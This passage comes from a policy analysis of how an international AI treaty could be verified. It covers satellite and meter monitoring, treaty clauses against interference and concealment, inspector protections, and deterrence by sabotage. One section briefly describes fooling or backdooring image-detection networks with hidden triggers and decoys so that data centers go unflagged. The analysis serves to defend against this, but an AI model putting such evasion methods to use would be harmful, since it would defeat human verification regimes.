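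All this assumes that experts can recognize a rigged device once they have taken it apart. That is reasonable for a simple power meter but not for a processor with billions of transistors. Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to scan a finished chip and confirm that its circuits match the published design. The difficulty of inspecting complex chips is a good reason to keep monitoring devices simple.

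### The systems that analyze the evidence

Even if every image and reading arrives intact, an attacker can target the software that interprets them. Programs that search satellite images for data centers learn from examples, and researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to an image can make such programs misread it. Jingjie He's *The emerging AI battlespace* (2026) draws on studies of patterns that hide objects from software searching aerial photographs, and of "backdoors" in networks trained on satellite images. A backdoor is a hidden rule planted during training, for instance by adding doctored examples. The program works normally until a particular mark appears in an image, then gives the answer the attacker wants.

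A state with a hidden data center could in principle use either method to keep software from flagging the building, but it is uncertain whether this would work in practice. A pattern has to fool a program whose details the state may not know, from different angles and in different weather. Paint on a roof would probably do little to change a radar echo. A person looking at the image might also notice a strange pattern that the software missed, although in a search of a whole country people would look mainly at what the software had flagged.

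To avoid relying on one detection program, the verifier can train several on separately collected examples and keep them secret. It can also have people examine a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing. Regular tests with known data centers would show whether detection had suddenly worsened, but they wouldn't reveal a backdoor that responded only to a mark the testers had never seen.

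An attacker could also use decoys to cause the software to flag too many buildings. If decoys tripled the number of suspicious buildings from 13 to 39, inspectors making 18 visits a year would need more than two years to check them all. Cheap decoys might fool the first search, but a second image or an electricity record would rule out most of them without a visit.

When software judges training records, the verifier and the suspected state may each accuse the other of changing the result. Both could receive the same signed, non-sensitive readings and analyze them separately. If their results differed, they could find the step where their calculations diverged. Only the trusted cluster could analyze secret material, such as a model's weights, so the cluster's security matters more than that of any single sensor.

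### Inspectors and the people who talk to them

Inspectors have faced violence. In May 2014 attackers struck a convoy carrying chemical weapons inspectors in Syria on its way to the site of a suspected chlorine attack. In April 2018 gunfire at a United Nations security team delayed another group of inspectors bound for Douma, near Damascus, who arrived two weeks after the suspected attack there. Two weeks would be more than enough time to remove the chips from a data center. Remote sensors would reduce the number of dangerous trips, but they are useless at undeclared sites.

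That same month, Dutch authorities expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had been preparing to break into the computer network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. An AI inspectorate's network would be at least as tempting a target, because it might contain the names of informants and collateral information about the world's most valuable models. The safest policy is for the inspectorate to hold as little information as possible. If the trusted cluster reports only "match" or "no match", hackers who break into the inspectorate can't steal a model from it, and they can't steal the names of whistleblowers who reported anonymously.

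Whistleblowers would need a way to reach the inspectorate that their government couldn't block, and satellite connections aren't reliable enough. During protests in January 2026, Iran briefly knocked Starlink terminals offline by imitating satellite signals, according to Samson and Brett. In 63 earlier experiments cited by Vanlyssel and colleagues, Starlink receivers coped well with false GPS signals because they compared information from several satellites. But a government using powerful equipment across whole cities may be able to disrupt receivers that researchers with a few transmitters could not. The private interviews that Baker and colleagues propose don't depend on a network that could be jammed, but the government could stop sending people to them.

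More often, a state withdraws its permission for monitoring. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 IAEA surveillance cameras. The agency then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and reinstalling the cameras would not have shown what happened while they were gone. In July 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation and the agency's inspectors left the country. Technology cannot force a government to let inspectors in; at most, it can make a refusal obvious within minutes and preserve the records made up to that point.

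### When the signal stops

Remote observers may be unable to tell whether a camera that goes dark has failed or been sabotaged. For years the OSCE, a European security organization, flew drones over eastern Ukraine to monitor a ceasefire, and the drones repeatedly lost their GPS signal. The monitors suspected jamming, but their reports noted that it could have come from anywhere within tens of kilometers, an area that included armies on both sides of the front line.

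Even when sabotage is obvious, identifying the saboteur takes time. Western governments didn't publicly blame Russia for the Viasat attack until almost eleven weeks later. In that time, the 10,000-chip site could complete about 25 training runs at the draft treaty's limit. Even when it is clear who caused the damage, it may not be clear whether they meant to. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), published two days after the drones hit Amazon's data centers, did not establish whether Iran had aimed at them.

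The verifier's judgment should depend on how often the equipment fails by itself. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a state will cheat this year, and that if it does, it will black out the monitoring at a site. Suppose too that monitoring at an honest site has a 40% chance of failing completely at some point in the year. After a blackout, the probability of cheating is:

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40) ≈ 12%

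If better equipment cut the accidental failure rate to 5%, the same blackout would raise the probability to 51%. Spare meters and separate power supplies therefore help even when they don't prevent sabotage, because they make an accident a less plausible excuse.

Small failures would still be common. If each of the site's 1,250 meters broke down once every ten years, one would fail about every three days. A verifier who treated each failure as a crisis would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and a cheater could exploit this by making failures gradually more frequent. One unmonitored server would need about ten years to perform the 10²⁴ FLOP that the whole site can perform in 69 hours, so the alarm should depend on how many chips are unmonitored and for how long.

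This makes finding out who caused an outage less urgent. States could agree in advance that unmonitored servers must be switched off, or that inspectors must arrive, before those servers could have done half of a prohibited run. For a complete blackout at the example site, the deadline would be about 35 hours. The operator would have to meet it whether the cause was a storm, a faulty cable or sabotage. An automatic shutdown would be the surest way to enforce the deadline, but it would also let a rival stop the data center just by jamming the monitors.

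## Which legal rules protect verification from interference

Jamming a rival's satellite may be illegal, depending on which treaties bind the state that does it. General international law has no rule designed to protect monitoring. Arms control treaties have banned interference with it since 1972, but each ban lasts only as long as the treaty that contains it. The United States and China have never had such a ban in force between them.

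### The formula in the ABM Treaty

Article XII of the ABM Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), set out a three-part formula that later treaties copied with changes:

- Each side uses its NTM "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law".
- Neither side interferes with NTM that the other is using in that manner.
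- Neither side uses "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by NTM.

The ban on interference therefore protects only lawful monitoring. It would not have covered an American spy plane over Soviet territory, because aircraft need permission to enter another country's airspace. Satellites don't need that permission because they pass above the airspace.

The ban on concealment exempted each side's current construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul practices, so a factory that had always done this work under a roof could continue to do so. The treaty also created a joint commission where either side could raise "unintended interference" without accusing the other of a violation.

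The treaty defined neither NTM nor interference. Gleason and Riesbeck (2020) explain that both governments wanted the vagueness because it protected intelligence sources, left room for new technology, and kept a potential cheater unsure of what the other side could see. They argue that this ambiguity effectively extended the ban to all of each side's military and intelligence satellites.

### What INF and New START changed

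The INF Treaty, in the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), left the word "deliberate" out of its ban on concealment, so proving a breach no longer required proving a state's intentions. In return, the treaty exempted cover associated with normal training, maintenance and operations at missile deployment areas, including weather shelters.

It also required each side to reveal some concealed missiles on request. Up to six times a year, either side could name a base for long-range road-mobile missiles. The other side then had six hours to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and move the missiles into the open, where they had to stay until twelve hours after the request. The bases held permitted missiles, such as the SS-25, that resembled the banned SS-20. The right to make these requests lasted three years at most.

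START I, signed in 1991, applied the same idea to radio signals. During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements of its performance, called telemetry. According to a State Department summary quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, neither side could deny the other full access to this information. The later New START treaty was weaker on this point and left the amount of telemetry to mutual agreement. START I is a useful precedent for AI because states accepted limits on secrecy in one technical channel while keeping it everywhere else.

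Article X of New START (U.S. Department of State, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010) kept all three parts of the formula. It banned concealment at test ranges but allowed it at bases for intercontinental missiles, and it allowed weather shelters for weapons generally.

### What lapsed in February 2026

New START expired on February 5, 2026. Article XIV allowed an extension of no more than five years, and the two governments had used all five in 2021. Keeping the treaty in force any longer would have required an amendment or a new agreement.

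Without New START, the United States and Russia each lost the right to as many as 18 inspections a year, and the two stopped exchanging about 2,000 notifications a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START treaty*. The bans on concealment and on interfering with each other's national technical means of verification (NTM) ended too. Wilson's *A New Era* also notes the end of the ban on interference.

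Nothing had replaced these rules by late October 2026. In September 2025 Russia had offered to observe the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*), so the offer would have done little to protect satellites from interference even if Washington had accepted it. The offer expired without an American reply (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). The Trump administration wanted talks that included China (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026).

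Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. If the deal existed, it would have expired in August. That month, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said that no dialogue was under way. On October 20 the Kremlin was still calling for talks, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*. The day before, Trump had left open the possibility of a discussion with Putin and Xi at a summit in November.

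The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests, has a non-interference clause and renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice. The clause protects only the means used to verify that treaty, so it gives little protection to a satellite that photographs missile bases. Gleason and Riesbeck overlooked this treaty when they described New START's clause as the only binding ban on interference left between the United States and Russia.

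The gap matters most in a crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if a missile-warning satellite went blind now, analysts could suspect that an attack had begun. Gleason and Riesbeck expected that, without the treaty, commanders would also have one less reason to wait before jamming a satellite, because military lawyers would no longer raise the issue of compliance.

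### Two multilateral precedents

In the Uppsala database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten bans on interference with national technical means (NTM) and seven bans on concealment. The treaty texts contradict their report that all of these bans are in bilateral treaties and that a multilateral AI treaty protecting NTM would be "novel".

Article XV of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed in 1990, contains all three parts of the ABM formula. It also extends the formula to "national or multinational technical means", so several states could share a satellite without losing the protection. Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is open to every state, also bans interference with NTM.

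The European treaty uses "substantively the same language" as New START, as Gleason and Riesbeck say. They say the same of the test ban treaty, but this is only half right because that treaty has no general ban on concealment. Instead, it gives states an explicit right to protect sensitive sites unrelated to nuclear testing. Its ban on interference is also broader, covering the treaty's own monitoring system as well as NTM.

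The Uppsala database may leave out the European treaty or classify these clauses differently. Most such clauses are bilateral, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues say. But contrary to their claim, a multilateral one would not be new, so the drafters of an AI treaty have two models to copy.

| Agreement | Ban on interference protects | Ban on concealment | Concealment it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | NTM | Yes, if deliberate | Existing construction and assembly practices |
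| INF, 1987 | NTM | Yes | Normal training, maintenance and operations in deployment areas |
| Conventional forces in Europe, 1990 | National or multinational means | Yes | Normal training, maintenance and operations |
| Nuclear test ban, 1996 | NTM and the treaty's monitoring system | No | Protection of unrelated sensitive sites |
| New START, 2010 | NTM | Yes | Cover at missile bases, weather shelters |
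| Draft AI agreement, 2025 | NTM | Yes, if deliberate | No exemption in the clause |

Neither multilateral clause offers much protection today. Russia left the European treaty in 2023, the United States and its allies then suspended their participation, and China was never a party. The test ban treaty isn't in force. The United States and China never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A state that has only signed a treaty must avoid defeating its purpose, which is a much weaker duty than obeying each clause.

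### What general law adds

Without a clause against interference, a state whose satellite has been attacked would turn first to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, to which all three powers are parties. The treaty makes space free for every state to use, and Article IX requires each state to act with "due regard" for the interests of others. A state must also consult beforehand if it expects its activities to cause potentially harmful interference. Gleason and Riesbeck note that many scholars think deliberate interference with a satellite violates the duty of due regard. They add that an attacker would be unlikely to consult its target first, and that failing to do so would itself be a breach. But the treaty doesn't define due regard or provide a procedure for settling disputes about it.

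The UN General Assembly's 1986 principles on remote sensing let states observe other countries from space without asking permission, and they entitle the observed country to buy the resulting data on reasonable terms. But the principles aren't binding, and they define remote sensing as observation for managing natural resources, land use and the environment. Checking a rival's data centers doesn't fit that definition well.

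Telecommunication law is more precise. Members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, must not cause harmful interference to each other's radio services, and the ITU's regulations also forbid false or misleading signals. These rules cover jamming a satellite's data link, spoofing its commands and drowning out the echoes that a radar satellite measures. They don't cover lasers, because the regulations stop at 3,000 gigahertz and a typical infrared laser operates at about 300,000. The ITU's constitution also lets states run their military radio installations as they wish, although states should avoid harmful interference as far as possible. The ITU has no power to punish members that break its rules.

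The UN Charter bans the use of force between states. Blowing up a satellite would probably count as force, but dazzling its camera for a minute probably would not. No agreed line separates the two, and no court has ruled on an attack in orbit.

Governments disagree about whether a cyber intrusion can be unlawful simply because it violates another state's sovereignty. In 2018 the British attorney general argued that international law has no specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, so an intrusion is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on coercive intervention. France said in 2019 that breaking into its computer systems can itself violate its sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, written by a group of legal experts in 2017, falls in between. Most of the group thought an intrusion violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage or stops equipment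 from working.

A lawyer could argue that fifty years of restraint have created a customary rule against interfering with NTM, but a state shouldn't rely on that argument. A customary rule forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The United States and Russia mostly refrained because treaties required them to, which is poor evidence of a separate rule. American officials also report that temporary interference with US military space systems now happens almost daily.

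### Is peacetime spying lawful?

Whether spying is lawful matters because the ABM formula protects only monitoring consistent with international law. If it were unlawful, a state could argue that the clause didn't cover it.

Those who consider peacetime spying lawful start from the principle that states may do whatever no rule forbids, which the Permanent Court of International Justice set out in the *Lotus* case in 1927. No general treaty bans peacetime espionage, and nearly every state that can spy does so. Countries punish the spies they catch, but under their own criminal law rather than international law.

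The opposing view, which the American jurist Quincy Wright argued in 1962, is that a spy who enters another country violates its territorial sovereignty. Widespread spying doesn't refute this view, because governments usually deny their spying, and they don't behave that way when they exercise a right. A middle position, which the Tallinn experts took on cyber espionage, is that spying is not unlawful in itself but the method may be. On this view, a state may intercept a signal from its own territory but may not break into a building.

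The middle position best fits what states do, and under it satellite surveillance is lawful. In 1962, however, the Soviet Union proposed a UN declaration under which collecting intelligence from space would be "incompatible with the objectives of mankind", and as late as 1979 a Soviet legal scholar argued that satellites acted unlawfully when they went beyond checking treaties. Gleason and Riesbeck doubt that Moscow ever fully accepted spying from orbit for other purposes, and they warn that Russia's acceptance could weaken without New START. But Russia would have trouble objecting, because its own satellites also spy for other purposes.

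Other ways of finding a hidden data center have less legal protection. A listening buoy inside a state's territorial waters needs that state's consent, as does a drone over its land. Recruiting an engineer as an informant is what Wright had in mind. When China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, it declared that it opposed the abuse of verification rights through "espionage or human intelligence". The test ban itself adds "respect for the sovereignty of States" to the usual condition on NTM. China would probably want the same words in an AI treaty, and could then argue that they exclude human informants.

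### Five cases

The table compares how these rules apply in peacetime to a state with no relevant treaty and to one that has accepted an AI treaty containing the ABM formula.

| Act | Without a treaty | With the ABM formula |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently blinding a satellite | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Briefly dazzling it with a laser | Disputed | Unlawful |
| Roofing over cooling equipment | Lawful | Disputed |
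| Hacking the operator's power meter to read it | Disputed | Disputed |
| Falsifying a meter that inspectors installed | Does not arise | Unlawful, but not under the NTM clause |
| Expelling an inspector | Lawful | Depends on the treaty's inspection rules |
| Restricting one's own imagery company | Lawful | Probably lawful |

Permanently damaging another state's satellite is hard to defend as consistent with due regard, whatever weapon is used. Briefly dazzling one with a laser is easier to defend, because the state responsible could say that it was protecting a sensitive site on its own territory, did no lasting harm and used no radio waves. The non-interference clause removes that defense, which is its clearest benefit.

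No general rule requires a company to leave its cooling units in view, so whether it may put a roof over them depends on how the treaty words its ban on concealment. Under the ABM Treaty's wording, the owner could say the roof was meant to reduce noise, not to hide anything. Under New START's wording, intent would matter less, but the owner could still deny that a roof is a "concealment measure" at all. If the company had left the cooling units exposed at every earlier data center and began covering them a month after its government signed the treaty, few observers would believe that the purpose was to reduce noise.

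A foreign agency might hack the operator's own power meter to learn how much electricity the site uses. This is espionage, and Britain and France would probably analyze its legality differently. If the agency also changed the readings or disabled the meter, more lawyers would call it unlawful.

If the host falsified a meter that inspectors had installed under an AI treaty, it would break the treaty's inspection terms, which it must carry out in good faith. But a clause modeled on the ABM Treaty's ban on interfering with national technical means (NTM) probably wouldn't protect the meter, because states use NTM without entering each other's sites. Such a clause would therefore probably leave out the devices that inspectors would rely on most inside a data center.

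A state has no general duty to admit inspectors, so without a treaty it can expel them at any time. Even under a treaty, it can often reject individual inspectors. In 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced IAEA inspectors. The agency's director condemned the move but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it. Under the stricter Chemical Weapons Convention, states can object to inspectors when they receive the list of names, but they can't remove a listed inspector from the team once they have notice of an inspection.

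Governments license their commercial satellite companies and can limit which images they sell. The Outer Space Treaty also requires states to supervise private activities in space. When the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images in 2025, it was restricting its own suppliers. A country that depended on bought images might argue that they were among the technical means "at its disposal", a phrase in the ABM formula. The argument has some basis in the text, but the supplying government could answer that a satellite it licenses is not another state's national means. Jamming a company's satellite would differ legally from limiting its sales, because the ITU's rules protect commercial radio services too.

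### Inspectors' immunities

Inspectors also need protection from arrest. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives them much the same immunities as diplomats while they are in the inspected country. The police may not detain them, their papers are inviolable, and officials can't prosecute them later for what they did on the job. The head of the convention's organization can waive the immunity of an inspector who abuses it. Inspectors under an AI treaty would not have these protections automatically, because they would not be diplomats and would be UN staff only if the treaty arranged it.

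Guards at a trusted cluster would have to search people for storage devices as they leave, but full diplomatic immunity would rule out searching inspectors without their consent, because a diplomat's person is inviolable. Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take storage devices or data out of a training facility, but this rule would mean little unless someone could check that inspectors followed it. An AI treaty could give inspectors immunity from arrest and prosecution but make them agree in advance to searches at the exits, with a colleague present. Their notes could go into a sealed container that both sides open later.

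### The protective clauses in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues put their clause on national technical means (NTM) in Article X of their draft. The clause borrows from the ABM Treaty and keeps the word "deliberate", but omits the exemption for existing practices. An accuser would therefore have to prove intent, while an honest company would have no safe harbor, which is the worst combination in the table of treaties. The clause also doesn't define NTM or mention commercial satellites or devices inside data centers.

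Any party may request a challenge inspection on the basis of credible information. If the agreement's Executive Council approves, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Until it does, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country can be subject to at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

The weak point is the requirement that the council approve inspections by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues say they modeled the provision on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that convention's council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The draft also requires the inspected state to approve the inspectors. Lists agreed in advance would keep that from becoming a second veto, but only if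 a state couldn't withdraw a name at the last minute.

Even the convention's rule may not be enough, since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to accuse a violator with a powerful patron. They would have an anomaly in the computing data trigger an inspection automatically. This would remove the political hesitation but require a low false-alarm rate, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

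The draft's dispute procedure is slow compared with the speed of training at the example site. An accused state has up to five days to explain itself. If the accuser waited for the explanation and the council then approved an inspection at once, access could come six days after the complaint. By then, the 10,000-chip cluster could have finished two prohibited training runs. The accuser can avoid this delay by requesting an inspection immediately.

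The whistleblower clause in Article X protects employees, contractors and public officials who report violations in good faith, along with their families. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them, and nondisclosure agreements do not bar them from reporting. Other countries must offer them asylum or humanitarian protection, along with travel documents and help leaving their country.

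Existing refugee law wouldn't reliably protect people who disclose their government's secrets. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution for particular reasons, such as their political opinions, and a state could claim that it was merely prosecuting someone for leaking secrets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the convention may need an amendment or a supplement. They cite American precedents for admitting people with sensitive knowledge, including a 1949 law that allows up to 100 defectors a year and a 1992 law that offered 750 visas to former Soviet scientists. Both laws let a country admit another country's experts. The draft would go further by barring a government from punishing its own officials for disclosing its secrets to a rival.

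China seems very unlikely to accept that, given its statement on human intelligence, and the United States would have to change its own secrecy laws. States might agree to a narrower clause. It could protect only reports of listed violations made to the inspectorate through an agreed channel, and leave ordinary espionage law in place for everything else.

Article XII conflicts with these protections. It lets parties take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort against a state that is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. An operation that shuts down a data center could also disable the meters and cameras inside, and the state that carried it out could claim that the missing evidence would have proved its case. The draft should forbid protective actions from targeting monitoring equipment and require whoever acts to preserve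 the records where possible. A clause like Article XII also can't authorize force against a country that never joined the agreement, because treaties don't bind outsiders and the UN Charter overrides conflicting agreements.

### What an AI clause should add

The simplest improvement would be to protect more than NTM. An AI treaty could combine the European treaty's "national or multinational technical means" with the test ban's protection of the whole monitoring system, and list the equipment it protects: meters, cameras, seals, network taps, attestation keys, trusted clusters, and the power and communication lines they need. Governments could still leave their spy satellites unspecified but list the commercial satellites that the inspectorate uses, which would reveal little because their orbits are public.

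Each state would also need to promise not to order its companies to withhold commercial images of data centers from the inspectorate. Governments will want a wartime exception, which would be the easiest part of the promise to abuse.

The treaty should also define interference. Damaging, disabling, delaying and falsifying are obvious candidates. Unauthorized access should count even if the intruder changes nothing, because someone who copies a meter's signing key can forge its readings months later. A joint commission like the ABM Treaty's could handle accidents. But missing the deadline for switching off unmonitored chips should be a breach even if an accident caused the monitoring outage.

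Ordinary business secrecy is harder to define. The ABM Treaty dealt with this problem by exempting existing practices, but a similar exemption for data centers would soon be out of date because their designs change every few years. An exemption for "normal operations" would lead to arguments about what is normal, since Chinese companies often put their substations indoors and American companies usually don't.

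A better rule would list what must stay observable at a declared site, such as the cooling equipment, the power connection and the number of racks going in. A company could hide everything else, including its customers' data, model weights and server layout, without giving a reason. It could build a roof over its cooling units after giving notice and supplying equivalent information, such as signed readings of the heat removed.

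At undeclared sites, a ban on disguising this equipment would instead let inspectors prove a violation even if they found no chips. A concealed cooling plant and substation might not prove that a banned cluster had ever been there, but the concealment would itself be a violation.

Finally, the protections should outlast the limits they help verify. New START's ban on interference expired on the same day as its cap on warheads. Either party could also have left the treaty on three months' notice, which is long enough for the example site to complete about 31 prohibited runs. An AI treaty could keep the meters, inspectors and bans on interference in place for a year or more after a state withdrew or the limits expired. A state that withdrew lawfully might still ignore these obligations, but doing so would violate the treaty.

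States could also agree on non-interference before they agree on limits on AI. Gleason and Riesbeck proposed a stand-alone agreement of this kind for American and Russian satellites. A formal treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the US Senate, so they suggested a non-binding memorandum as a fallback. Breaking a memorandum has political consequences but violates no law. Even so, a memorandum would give the United States and China more protection than they have now.

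## What political arrangements could keep monitoring in place

Even a treaty that forbids interference with monitoring can't stop a government from leaving once monitoring becomes too burdensome. Monitoring will last only while each side thinks it gains more from watching the other than it loses by being watched.

### Access that reveals too much

Daley starts from an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. The monitoring state therefore needs a minimum amount of access to trust the agreement, and there is a maximum amount the monitored state can allow and still feel safe. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, the two can't agree, even if both want to limit their weapons.

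Hourly electricity readings at the 10,000-chip site from the earlier examples could expose a three-day banned run, but they would also show when each permitted training run started, how often it crashed and how quickly the engineers restarted it. These details are collateral information because the verifier doesn't need them to judge compliance.

The United Nations inspections in Iraq are the best-known case of a government using inspection access for another purpose. After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN commission called UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons. It put video cameras in factories and relayed the pictures to Baghdad by radio. In March 1999 the Washington Post reported, citing American officials and documents, that US intelligence had hidden antennas in the relay equipment and used them to listen to the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM.

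The inspections ended in December 1998, when UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq just before American and British forces began four days of bombing. The targets included the security services that protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors had also tried to search those services' buildings. It is unclear how much the inspections contributed to the choice of targets. But Iraqi officials had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and the complaint was partly true.

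UN inspectors didn't return for almost four years. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, so Iraq had spent years obstructing a search for stockpiles that no longer existed. Iraq feared espionage, but Saddam also wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons, and Iraq had lied about its biological program until 1995. Iraq might therefore have obstructed the inspectors even if none of them had been spying. Still, the case is a reason not to treat every refusal of access as proof of a violation.

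### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley thinks that building sensors that reveal more about compliance and less about everything else would solve only part of the problem, because software that can find a prohibited training run in a stream of data can also find secrets in it. A series of harmless-looking totals may show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images and the laboratory's hiring and publications, these totals may show when its next model is due. A rival can also store the data and analyze them years later with better AI.

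Daley describes a feedback loop. A government that fears spying releases less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive access, which makes the first government fear spying even more. Better analysis lowers the minimum access the verifier needs, but also the maximum the monitored state can safely give. If the maximum falls faster than the minimum, better analysis leaves less room for agreement.

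Daley argues for this but gives no example of a negotiation that better instruments ruined. The test ban talks are evidence against it, since Washington reduced the number of inspections it wanted from about 20 to seven as seismology improved. But his worry is more plausible for AI than for nuclear tests, because better meters inside a data center would expose secrets, while seismometers outside the Soviet Union could improve without doing so.

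His main remedy is "filterability", which means separating the answer about compliance from everything else the monitoring could reveal. The parties would first agree on what an adversary might try to learn. Technical experts would then test how much each device leaks, including when someone queries it many times or combines its output with other data. The agreement would limit how long anyone could keep the data, and the monitored state would get records that let it check how the other side had handled that data.

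Repeated questions are a danger even if each answer is only yes or no. Suppose a verifier may ask whether a site used more than a certain amount of compute last quarter. One answer reveals little, but if the verifier can choose a new amount each time, each answer can halve the remaining range, and ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Fixing the amount in the agreement would prevent this. The trusted cluster that reports only "match" or "no match" applies the same idea.

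Daley cites recent work on "minimal disclosure" that measured and reduced the leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He says this demonstrates the method but doesn't show that a whole regime could keep its secrets from a hostile state. No filter could stop intelligence agencies from combining its answers with information from elsewhere.

### How much doubt is acceptable

Some doubt about compliance will always remain, and governments have to decide how much they can tolerate. Daley supports this point with Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and the dispute over nuclear tests in underground cavities. A large enough cavity muffles a test's seismic signal, but the practical importance of this effect depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and whether the explosion would stay contained. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions that most favored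 a cheater, while supporters emphasized how hard it would be to hide a test this way and what would happen to a state caught cheating.

A simple formula shows why the penalty matters. Suppose a successful violation is worth G to a state, while detection would stop the project and cost the state a penalty of L. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of detection is greater than:

G ÷ (G + L)

If a state values successful cheating at 10 and faces a penalty of 5 if caught, the verifier needs a 67% chance of detection to deter it. Raising the penalty to 20 lowers this to 33%. But if the state values successful cheating at 1,000, the same penalty requires a 98% chance. Two experts could therefore agree about every sensor but disagree about whether verification is adequate, because they disagree about how much a cheater would gain.

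For AI, governments would have to decide how large an undeclared run the verifier must be able to detect, how quickly, and how to count a run spread over several companies. Daley expects some technical objections to reveal real defects and others to be attempts to kill the agreement. He proposes testing them under threat models that both sides accepted in advance, with disclosed funding, independent replication and stated uncertainty. A panel with security clearances would handle the sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions, so that the results didn't show cheaters how to avoid detection. This could stop opponents from inventing a new objection every time agreement was near, but only if both governments trusted the panel.

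### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centers. A state that expected sabotage would have little reason to try.

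Such deterrence is attractive because it needs no inspectors, treaty or trust. The states with the most to fear from a rival's lead would do the enforcing, and the major powers already have the hackers and missiles to do it. It also gives states a way to respond to a violator who ignores every protest.

But the attacker has to know when to strike, and outside observation can't show what chips are computing. In the earlier example of a monitoring blackout with unreliable equipment, the probability of cheating was about 12%. A state that attacked after every such blackout would hit an innocent state about seven times out of eight, and that state might have nuclear weapons. Destroying a data center doesn't eliminate copies of the model stored elsewhere or its engineers' knowledge. A government that expects attacks also has good reason to bury its data centers and scatter its chips, which makes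 monitoring harder.

Declarations create a conflict, because a list that tells inspectors which data centers to visit could also help an attacker choose targets. The danger is smaller for large commercial sites, since outsiders have already located many of them. It is greater for military sites and for details that satellites can't show, such as which data center is running the most important job or which transformer would take longest to replace. Inspectors may need some of these details, but the general declaration could leave them out.

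In 1988, India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of where those facilities are. An AI agreement could similarly ban attacks on declared data centers, which would give states a reason to declare them. Those who favor deterrence could keep the threat of sabotage for hidden sites, where inspectors would help least. However, the India-Pakistan agreement has no inspections, so neither country can use it to check that the other's list is complete.

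A state could also commit to its list without revealing it. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed such a cryptographic escrow for nuclear declarations in 2019. An escrow for data centers would work like the commitments in a training record. The state would hash each address together with a long random number and hand over only the hashes. If its rival later found a suspicious building, the state would have to reveal the matching entry or admit that the building wasn't on the list. Inspectors would still learn the address of every site they visited, so the method would only delay the exposure of a state's data centers.

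### A state that expects a decisive lead

This all assumes that both sides want an agreement. A state that expects to win a lasting monopoly on advanced AI has little reason to accept monitoring, because any warning that monitoring gives its rivals reduces its advantage. Daley accepts this objection. He considers an agreement in which states declare large training runs and let others monitor them, without necessarily capping them. Even this limited agreement appeals more to the state that is behind than to the leader.

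He thinks the objection fails when both sides expect development to continue, neither believes that a small lead would become permanent, and the harm from an emergency response to a rival's sudden advance outweighs the benefit of secrecy. Suppose the leading side has some chance of a permanent monopoly and otherwise expects a damaging surprise from its rival, and monitoring would rule out both. If it values the monopoly four times as much as it fears the surprise, it should accept monitoring only if it puts its chance of a monopoly below 20%.

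Current statements from Washington suggest a higher estimate. An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls American laboratories' lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models and says China is probably many years behind in chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Officials have reasons to sound confident in public, so these remarks are only rough evidence of what the government believes.

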